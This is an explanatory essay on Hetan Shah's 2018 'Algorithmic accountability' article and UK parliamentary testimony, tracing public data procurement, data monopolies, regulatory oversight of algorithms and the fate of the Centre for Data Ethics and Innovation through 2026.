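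The algorithms have changed most since 2018. A company that wanted to predict kidney injury then needed hospital records to train its model. A large language model is trained mainly on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and can then summarise a clinic letter or draft a reply to a taxpayer without training on the department's files. The supplier hardly needs the public body's data for such work. The most capable models are also extremely expensive to train, so only a few companies make them, whereas Shah expected suppliers to multiply. Suppliers of such tools have probably gained bargaining power, though competition among them and models that anyone can download limit the gain. Shah's claim still holds quite well where the task is to predict something from records that only the state has, such as which patients will deteriorate. A department also needs its own data to test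 whether a general model works for the people it serves.

### Data monopolies and the five-year proposal

Shah also worried about the data monopolies of private companies. Weller told the MPs that these monopolies sustain themselves because a company with a lot of data attracts more, and new entrants find it very hard to catch up. Mergers add to the problem. After Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the European Commission established that Facebook could match the accounts of people who used both, and the MPs noted that combining datasets can be a key motive for such purchases. The IMF (2021) adds that companies tend to collect too much data and then keep them from others who could use them well.

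Shah's criticism of private monopolies is largely consistent with his advice that public bodies exploit their own, because he opposes exclusive contracts and wants public bodies to use their position to get better terms, not to shut other users out. According to Khan, Shah's article envisages a "Data Commons" in which ultimate ownership of data returns to the public, who could then do without exclusive contracts and demand high standards from any contractor. A commons is a resource that a community shares under its own rules. Shah's remark to the MPs about "a public infrastructure" is a separate point, which referred to the technology and not to data.

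Shah made a more specific proposal in *Use our personal data for the common good*, published in *Nature* in April 2018, shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Technology companies could use the data they gather for a limited period, perhaps five years. The data would then pass to a national charitable corporation, which would give certified researchers access under scrutiny. Companies would become "data stewards" instead of owners. Shah was inspired by the biologist John Sulston, who had fought to keep the human genome open to all scientists while a competitor tried to make it proprietary. In an interview with Research Professional News, *Data held by industry should be used for public good, says Shah* (2018), he compared the scheme to the expiry of drug patents. Without it, he feared, companies might still have exclusive use of valuable personal data 15 or 20 years after collecting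 them.

The comparison with patents is strongest on incentives. A patent lasts long enough to reward an inventor, and five years is probably long enough to reward a company for most data, since advertisers value recent searches far more than old ones. Companies also collect much of their data while running their services, and would continue to do so. But they might delete valuable records before the five years were up, or keep only the conclusions they had drawn from them. The law would also have to specify whether companies must hand over models trained on the data.

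Privacy is a harder problem, because a drug formula contains no personal information. People who gave their messages to a social network did not agree to let a charity keep them. Data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, while Shah's scheme would preserve the data for new uses. Removing names does not always protect privacy, since a few dates and places can identify a person. Users could not simply decide individually, either. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes the use of data, points out in its case against data ownership that personal data are often about several people at once. A photograph of a party or a record of a conversation has no single owner who could consent to the transfer.

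Old data would be useful to a historian or to an epidemiologist studying slow changes in health, but much less so to an official responding to this month's unemployment. Shah's other proposal in the same article, to give national statistical offices anonymised access to large private datasets under openly specified conditions, suits the official better. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 already provided for such access. By giving old data to researchers, the five-year rule would get some public benefit from private data, but it would do little about monopoly. A rival search engine or social network needs current data, which the established company would still have to itself.

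### Procurement and data trusts since 2018

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee accepted much of Shah's argument about public data. In its May 2018 report, it told the government to negotiate for better services and for transparency, and "not simply accept what the developers offer". It asked the Crown Commercial Service, which arranges purchasing for public bodies, to commission a review from the Alan Turing Institute or similar experts. The review would set out a model for buying algorithms developed with private partners. The committee called this urgent, because public bodies were already making deals without national guidance.

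It also wanted the government to explore data trusts as a forum for negotiating these deals. A data trust is an arrangement for sharing data under agreed terms that protect those with an interest in the data. The government told the MPs that such a trust would protect privacy, represent the interested parties in its governance and share the value of the data fairly. The attraction for a hospital is that it would no longer have to negotiate alone with a company like Google. The 2017 Budget had set aside £75 million for recommendations from a review of AI, including exploratory work on data trusts.

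The government replied in September 2018, in the *6th Special Report* (2018) of what is now the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Journalists interpreted the reply differently. Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee's report on algorithms* (2018) called it "overwhelmingly positive", while Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported that the government had apparently rejected the procurement review. The Register (2018) was probably closest in reporting that the government seemed to agree but made no firm commitments. The government said only that the Crown Commercial Service would "explore the points raised by the committee".

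The government later adopted some of these proposals in other ways. In 2019 the health department told NHS organisations not to enter exclusive arrangements for raw data, almost exactly as Shah had asked. In its 2020 guidelines on buying AI, the government warned against depending on a single supplier. Three pilots of data trusts, on food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and city data in Greenwich, reported in 2019. They tested whether organisations could share data for a common purpose, but none was the forum for deals with algorithm developers that the MPs had in mind.

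Guidance does not help much if the officials negotiating lack the skills to use it. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) found long-standing problems with the quality and sharing of government data, and a shortage of digital skills. Of the 72 outdated computer systems that the government had ranked as highest-risk and a priority for repair, 21 still had no funding for the work. A department with these problems may be unable to extract a unique dataset it holds, let alone judge what it is worth to a supplier. The government has since created a Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence, which brings buyers and technologists together, according to Civil Service World's *MPs 'must wait' for answers to concerns about departments' tech procurement*. The centre addresses Shah's complaint about confidence more directly than any model contract does.

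The Labour government elected in 2024 also promised a National Data Library to make public data easier to use. The AI plan it adopted in January 2025 recommended offering at least five valuable public datasets to researchers and companies. If every company gets access on the same published terms, the library will meet Shah's conditions on exclusivity and openness. Whether to charge companies is a separate and difficult decision, because a high price would favour the big firms whose monopolies worried him.

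The most prominent recent NHS data contract only partly meets Shah's standards. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir, an American data-analysis company, to supply software that connects hospitals' data, for up to £330 million over seven years. The NHS keeps control of the data, and Palantir may not use them for its own purposes. These terms are much better than those of the Royal Free's first agreement, but NHS England published the contract with much of the text blacked out. Palantir also has bargaining power without owning the data. It began working for the NHS in March 2020 for a fee of £1, and the more hospitals organise their work around its software, the more it will cost the NHS to replace it.

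## Deciding who oversees algorithms

In the abstract of *Algorithmic accountability*, Shah argues that all regulators, not only those for data, "need to wake up" to changing technology. A contract with a supplier can protect the patients or taxpayers whose data it covers, but a tenant turned down by a letting agent's software has no such contract, so someone needs legal powers over the letting agent.

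The Information Commissioner may not be able to oversee algorithms alone, even though most algorithms that judge people use personal data. Amoore told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that her researchers were at a border targeting centre in Manchester, where officials analysed data on citizens for signs of risk, while the Commissioner's staff were also visiting. The staff could ask how the centre used the data but not what kind of analysis it was doing. Some harms also involve no personal data. The Royal Statistical Society wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to examine pricing algorithms, which may weaken competition even when sellers use them independently.

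### One regulator or many

Darren Jones, an MP who had worked in energy and telecoms, asked the witnesses whether those industries' system of regulation would suit algorithms. The regulators, Ofgem and Ofcom, set rules, demand explanations when something looks wrong and can force companies to change. Jennings thought algorithms should fit into the same system, so the energy regulator should deal with any bias in a program that recommends tariffs based on a household's electricity use. A separate regulator for algorithms would have to keep consulting the energy regulator and every other industry's regulator. Shah agreed that oversight should be organised by sector.

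Amoore disagreed. Software companies want products that any industry can use, because those earn the most, and she had traced one from detecting casino fraud to predicting crime. A gambling regulator that had approved the original would have had no say over its second use, and whoever supervised the police might not have known where it came from. Weller agreed with her, and Jennings accepted that developers often reuse machine-learning frameworks from one field in another.

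Both arguments are sound. An overseer has to understand energy to judge whether a tariff is fair, and criminal justice to judge whether a prison sentence is. But it also needs to know a model's history to notice when a police force is using the model on people unlike those in its training data, and a regulator confined to one industry may see only part of that history. Sector regulators therefore need a way to share what they find.

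Some activities have no sector regulator. Shah took two of his examples from hiring, which has no equivalent of Ofgem, the energy regulator. A rejected applicant can go to the Information Commissioner about her data or to an employment tribunal about discrimination, but neither is responsible for checking recruitment software across the industry.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received differing proposals for overseeing algorithms. The Oxford Internet Institute wanted an AI watchdog with the power to inspect. Nesta, an innovation charity, preferred an advisory body that could investigate and recommend but not approve or certify. The Royal Society favoured sector regulation, as did Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, who saw no need for an AI regulator but was already bringing the sector regulators together to discuss AI. The committee similarly recommended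 a review of what each main regulator was doing, and asked the Commissioner to assess whether she needed more powers where a regulator did not treat algorithms as a priority. Shah held much the same view, expecting the Commissioner to look across all sectors while each regulator's board considered its own.

Amoore also asked where a person should seek redress when one algorithm uses the output of another. For example, a letting agent might reject a tenant because of a score that a credit agency calculated from a bank's records. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the credit agency and the bank but not the letting agent. A single place to complain would help the tenant, even if the regulators stayed separate.

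### What happened to Shah's four requests

Shah asked the MPs to write to the regulators, tell public bodies that their datasets were valuable, strengthen the Information Commissioner and get universities to teach data ethics. The request about datasets contributed to the committee's advice on procurement.

Norman Lamb, the committee's chair, said it would take up the idea of writing to the regulators. In its report, the committee gave the Commissioner and the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the larger task of reviewing the regulators' work. In February 2024 ministers did almost exactly what Shah had suggested, asking regulators to publish their approach to AI by the end of April. The government also promised £10 million for the regulators' AI expertise, according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024). Split equally among a dozen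 regulators, that would be little more than £800,000 each, not enough to hire many specialists at the salaries AI companies pay.

Shah wanted the Information Commissioner to have a better funding model and an advisory committee on algorithms. In February 2018 the government announced new charges, under which large organisations would pay her office more. The Cambridge Analytica scandal then exposed a gap in her powers. When she demanded the company's records that March, it did not hand them over, and she had to obtain a High Court warrant. The law made refusal a crime but did not let a court order disclosure. The scandal probably did more than any witness to bring about the government's amendment to the Data Protection Bill, which allowed courts to order disclosure.

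### Four advisory bodies

Regulators mostly enforce existing rules. By the end of 2017 there were also four plans, easily confused with each other, for a body that would consider what the rules should be.

| Body | Proposer | Task | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data ethics council | Royal Statistical Society | Build agreement on standards and ethics; advise government, companies and the public | Independent of government, with no regulatory function |
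| Stewardship body | Royal Society and British Academy | Watch over the governance of data use and point out gaps | Independent, but in close contact with decision-makers |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | The government | Review the governance of data and AI; advise ministers and regulators | Inside government at first, with a statutory footing planned |
| Convention on Data Ethics and Artificial Intelligence | Nuffield Foundation, with partners | Promote trustworthy data practices that people can understand and challenge | Independent, with charitable funding |

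The Commons committee had called for a data ethics council in 2016, and the government agreed to create one. A year later it replied that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter. In 2018 the MPs complained that the two academies' report had not addressed algorithms more generally. By then ministers had announced the Centre, with £9 million in funding.

Among the witnesses, it was Weller who pressed for the stewardship body. Shah agreed that things were heading that way and said the body would ask what was missing and how existing regulators should change, but he credited the idea to the two academies. The council was his own society's policy. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, in the article itself he supports independent deliberative bodies in general and gives the Ada Lovelace Institute, which grew out of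 the Nuffield plan, as his example. He hoped that such bodies would do "more reflective work" and help to set standards. A charitably funded institute can criticise a minister without risking its budget, but the minister can ignore it.

### The Centre's decline

The Centre was closer to ministers, who could also shut it down. It got an advisory board in November 2018. It worked on a transparency standard for public bodies in 2021, which became the government's register of algorithms, and on a collection of techniques for checking AI systems in 2023. Computer Weekly reported that it served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state in five years.

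The Centre never got an Act of Parliament to define its role and protect its existence. A former board member, quoted in NotLtd's *UK government quietly disbands AI ethics advisory board*, recalled that people first assumed it would either get one or move to arm's length from government. Instead, it became a directorate of a government department. Its advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, weeks before Britain hosted a global summit on AI safety. According to The Next Web's *UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector* (2023), the public announcement came more than two weeks later and gave little explanation.

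In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The official notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, says the new name reflects the unit's mission more accurately. Although "adoption" had replaced "ethics" in the name, a minister later told Parliament that the remit had not changed, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). Olhede and Wolfe had written in 2018 that debate about algorithms seesaws between enthusiasm for progress and concern about privacy and ethics, and the two names fit that description.

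The unit lasted less than another year. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), explains how the department divided the unit's work in January 2025. The Government Digital Service took over algorithmic transparency, a unit for AI opportunities took over the checking of AI systems, and a team for digital inclusion took over research on public attitudes. The work continued, but no single body was now responsible for identifying gaps. Because the Centre had no statutory basis, ministers could make these changes without a vote in Parliament. In 2018 the MPs had wanted the law to require the Centre to report to Parliament every year, but this never became law.

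### Oversight in late 2026

Britain still has no general AI law and no AI regulator. It relies on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Jennings and Shah recommended much the same approach in 2017. The regulators for data, competition, communications and finance have worked together since 2021 in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. This partly meets Amoore's objection, but the forum does not cover policing and border control, where she had seen the problem.

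Speaking about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, a government spokesperson conceded in September 2026 that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". These models strengthen Amoore's argument because a bank, a hospital and a police force may all use the same one. The financial regulator can check the bank's lending, but it would be wasteful for every regulator to test the underlying model separately.

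Ministers have moved cautiously towards central powers over the companies that make these models. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. That month, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by December the government had decided to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. These plans would do little about ordinary credit scores or councils' fraud detectors, which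 existing regulators would still oversee.

In 2026 a new prime minister decided to abolish the technology department that had housed the Centre and to share out its functions. Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, published by BCS, the professional body for computing, that a minister for AI now attends cabinet and that a new AI Taskforce will sit at the centre of government. In the article, a BCS fellow welcomes the cabinet post but warns against disrupting AI governance.

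### Diverse teams, ethics training and codes of conduct

Regulators usually get involved after a system has been built. Shah also wanted to influence the people who build these systems, through a more diverse workforce, ethics training and codes of conduct for data scientists. He told the MPs that the profession was still fairly small, so there was a chance to "get in there from the start".

Each measure deals with a different weakness. Weller pointed out that a hiring system can discriminate without any training data, because its designer had a certain kind of person in mind. A more varied team is more likely to notice this. Training should help with faults that come from ignorance, and Jennings thought many developers did not know how bias gets into a model. A code gives an employee grounds to refuse a bad instruction. But anyone may work as a data scientist, so someone who breaks the code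 cannot be barred from practising, as a doctor can. The Royal Statistical Society admitted in 2017 that the profession had few standards.

Amoore doubted that such measures could reach far enough. She told the MPs that "the horse has already bolted", because developers had released powerful algorithms that anyone could download and it was almost impossible to trace where they had gone. Training designers in ethics would not stop someone else from taking their code and using it to rank job applicants.

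Jennings had partly answered this earlier in the hearing, saying that responsibility lies with the organisation that trains the algorithm and uses it to make recommendations, not with the researcher who posted it. A code of conduct could therefore bind that organisation's data scientists, wherever the software came from. Shah suggested making the free libraries of code more diverse, since people outside their own field of expertise rely on them. Because the code is easy to copy, one improvement would reach everyone who downloads the new version. Neither answer works against someone who means to do harm or who belongs to no profession, so the law has to deal with those cases.

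Professional standards have developed since then. In 2022 an alliance of professional bodies, including Shah's former society, began to certify data scientists. BCS now leads a government-backed consortium that aims to make AI auditing a recognised profession. Penketh reports that the consortium was launching in 2026. If it succeeds, regulators will be able to call on qualified auditors. However, auditors may be slow to find fault with companies that pay their fees.

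### Public participation

Denmark tried profiling families with an algorithm to identify vulnerable children early. The scheme drew widespread criticism and ended. More accurate predictions, a right of appeal and a well-trained team would have improved it, but they would not have settled whether the state should score families at all.

Shah thinks narrower fixes leave democratic questions open. In his abstract, he lists public participation and the public interest among the concerns that would remain even if everything else worked. He calls for institutions that can develop a "shared vision of what sort of algorithmic society we are seeking to build". A regulator cannot supply that vision by itself because it applies aims that others have chosen. Political advertising makes the problem harder because an algorithm that targets voters can affect the process by which the public would decide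 what to allow.

One objection is that most people know too little about machine learning to decide such things. The literature review in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* finds this concern in several papers, including Shah's. It matters less for some questions than for others. Amoore suggested that inferences drawn from correlations might have no place in criminal justice, and a citizen can have a reasonable view on that without knowing how a neural network works. For technical matters, the review mentions a suggestion that lay people judge the experts' conduct, such as whether they accept outside scrutiny.

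Ensuring that public participation influences policy is harder. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 members of the public to consider face recognition and similar technologies. They called for new legislation and an independent body to oversee it. They showed that ordinary people can reach detailed conclusions on a technical subject, but the government did not have to act on those conclusions. Shah's proposal would be stronger if it required ministers to respond to the public's recommendations.

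### How later writers have used the article

Khan uses the article as a practical guide. She calls it an op-ed, sorts its recommendations by who should act on them (practitioners, regulators or public bodies) and applies them to the failures of 2020. She accepts Shah's argument without testing it.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* treats the article more critically. It searched two research databases and found 541 papers on trust and AI in the public sector. Among those arguing about what ought to happen, Shah's was one of 13 on how citizens come to trust public institutions. The review takes several points from him, including the importance of data protection law, discrimination law and sector-specific rules. It also cites him for the view that careful communication can strengthen trust, but immediately counters it with O'Neill's example of the reports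 on animal experiments.

The review's main argument, that the EU wrongly treats "trustworthy" as meaning "acceptably risky", does not depend on Shah. The review shares his distinction between trust and trustworthiness but draws it mainly from philosophers and trust researchers. It also cites him among its sources for a list of accountability measures that includes counterfactual explanations, an idea that came partly from Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the review's three authors.
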